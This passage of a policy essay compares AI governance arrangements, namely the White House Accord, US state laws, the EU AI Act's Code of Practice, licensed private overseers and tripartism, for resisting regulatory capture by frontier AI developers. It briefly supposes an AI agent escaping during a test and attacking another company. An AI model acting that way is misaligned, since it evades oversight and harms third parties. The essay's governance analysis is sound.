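American accounting reform only partly separated auditors from the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a board committee, and created a public body to inspect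 auditors. The White House Accord also has a board committee, but nobody inspects the auditors, and the Accord does not bar a firm from designing a company's safeguards and then auditing them.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it leaves most of the detail to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted with input from companies. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office another adequate way of doing so. The European Commission warned that developers that don't sign might receive more requests for information.

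The signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but it must prove compliance in a less convenient way.

Under the safety chapter, a developer is asked to define in advance how much risk it will accept, with a margin for error, and not to release a model that exceeds that level. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. With some exceptions, it must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The developer pays these evaluators, while taxpayers fund the AI Office. The public sees much less information than the AI Office does, since signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that helps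 to assess or reduce the risk.

As in California, the company in the invented case would propose its own threshold. But the AI Office could tell the company that five hours was too low for such a capable model and that it had therefore failed in its duty under the Act. Officials could then ask for the attack team's records, test the model themselves and, if necessary, restrict it. None of the American arrangements gives anyone a comparable chance to reject a company's threshold.

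The potential fine is also much larger. Three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its early 2026 rate, would be about $980 million, more than 300 times Illinois's highest penalty for a single violation.

These powers are still largely untried. The AI Office began enforcement in August 2026 with formal requests for information. Developers don't need the Office's approval to launch a model, so its evaluators have little time to object if a report arrives just before release. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and by then few people will still be using them. If officials can't judge whether a company's threshold is reasonable, the company in effect decides, much as it does in California.

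### Competing private overseers

If governments can't hire enough experts, they could license private organisations that can. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a government commission that would license several private overseers. Each would write its own standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers could choose an overseer or opt out. A certified developer couldn't be sued for harm caused by other people misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

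Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when an agent escapes during a test and attacks another company. Ball suggests that lawmakers could also limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Without some limit, the proposal would remove the threat of lawsuits for the disasters that worry people most, although bankruptcy already weakens that threat for smaller developers.

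In the invented case, an overseer might require safeguards to last 20 hours. The company would have to improve them, release the model without legal protection, or find an overseer that accepts eight hours.

Ball expects companies to shop around for a lenient overseer. To deter this, the commission can revoke a negligent overseer's licence, and all its clients then lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a strict overseer costs a developer $30 million a year more than a lenient one, and losing protection would cost the developer $600 million. The lenient overseer is cheaper on average unless its chance of losing its licence is more than 5 percent a year.

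The threat of revoking an overseer's licence may be weakest when it matters most, which is when several large developers use the same lax overseer. Officials can easily revoke the licence if the overseer's only client is one small developer. But if four of the largest developers use it, revocation would expose all four to lawsuits at once, and officials might look for a reason to avoid that. Companies could then protect themselves by using the same lax overseer, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

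Car inspections show how this kind of competition can go wrong. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), a study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests, found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. But drivers lose nothing when a garage loses its licence, so they have less reason to avoid a lax inspector than developers would have under Ball's proposal.

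Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must choose a licensed regulator but may switch to another. The government sets the outcomes that regulators have to achieve, so officials can measure regulators' performance against them.

Measuring outcomes works well for common harms, such as fraud, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict overseer's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient one's clients have a 1 percent chance. After five years, the lenient overseer still has a 95 percent chance of a clean record. Officials would have to judge the overseers' methods instead. That takes expertise, and a shortage of expertise in government was a reason for using private overseers.

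Private overseers would also need to recruit from the companies they oversee. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the overseers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These limits are stricter than those the Accord or the state laws place on auditors.

### Where companies can still exert influence

The table shows how well each arrangement closes the main routes to influence.

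| Route | White House Accord | SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code | Private governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a weak standard | Open | Open, but the public can read the standard | Open, but the public can read the standard | Partly closed, because officials can reject it | Partly closed, because the overseer writes it |
| Choosing a friendly checker | Open | No outside checker to choose | Open | Partly closed, because officials can run their own tests | Open, apart from the threat to the overseer's licence |
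| Hiding evidence from the checker | Open | Mostly open, apart from whistleblowers | Closed by law | Closed by law | Depends on the overseer's terms |
| Hiding evidence from the public | Open | Partly closed | Partly closed, with redactions | Mostly open | Depends on the overseer's terms |
| Offering checkers future jobs | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open, though Ball would limit hiring from industry |
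| Lobbying against enforcement | Nothing to enforce | Harder, with a separate attorney general in each state | Harder, for the same reason | Open | Harder if several institutions appoint the commission |

Combining these arrangements would help because they have different weaknesses. For example, if an Illinois auditor could report to the AI Office, officials would have evidence they could use to reject a weak standard. But the public would still depend on what companies and officials chose to release.

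### Letting public-interest groups into the room

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators and companies usually get better results by cooperating than by fighting. But cooperation requires trust, discretion and regular contact, which also make it easier for a company to capture its regulator. To guard against this, they proposed tripartism, which brings in a third party such as a consumer group or a trade union. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same right as the regulator to go to court.

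Each right supports the others. A group that can read the attack team's report but can't attend the meeting might learn about a bad compromise too late. One that attends but can't sue is easy to ignore. With all three rights, a group in the invented case could see the eight-hour result, argue for 20 hours and take the company to court if officials gave in.

Tripartism also makes it more expensive for a company to keep a flaw quiet, because more parties know about it. Suppose the company would gain $40 million by hiding the flaw. If only one official knows, it can spend up to the full $40 million on that official. If nine groups also know, it has to win over all ten parties and can afford an average of only $4 million each.

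A group could itself be captured, or could block a sensible compromise to please its donors. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for its seat, so that a group too lenient with the industry would risk losing its place to a tougher one.

The American testing framework is far from this. Even the publication that ARI and its allies asked for would give these groups only part of the first right and neither of the other two. Congress would probably have to create the right to sue, and without a regulator that decides on releases, the groups would have no negotiation to join. The EU could try tripartism more easily, by inviting a group to the AI Office's talks with a developer.

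Classified information is the hardest obstacle, but it affects only part of the decision. Nobody needs a security clearance to know how long the experts took to break the safeguards, whether the company fixed the problem or what the contract with its auditor allows. Officials could share these facts under a confidentiality agreement that covers trade secrets and unfixed flaws. The classified part might be the government's threshold for dangerous hacking, or whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct.

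A representative with a security clearance could examine that part. British courts already use special advocates, lawyers with clearances who act for people excluded from secret hearings. America's foreign intelligence court can appoint cleared outsiders to argue points the government might not raise. In an AI review, the representative could question the testers, object in writing and ask a judge to review the decision in a closed hearing.

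This would be weaker than real tripartism. A special advocate who has seen the secret evidence normally can't discuss it with the client, and a representative would face the same restriction with the groups that chose them. The government, which grants the clearances, could also turn down its toughest critics. Few people would have clearance, so other groups couldn't easily compete for the seat, and that competition is supposed to keep the representative honest.

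Lawmakers could reduce these problems by letting the groups nominate candidates, giving each representative a fixed term and having a court review any refusal of clearance. The representative could also publish whether they agreed with each decision, without revealing any secret reasons. For the invented model, the public might learn only that the representative had objected to the release, but under the current American framework it wouldn't know that anyone had checked.
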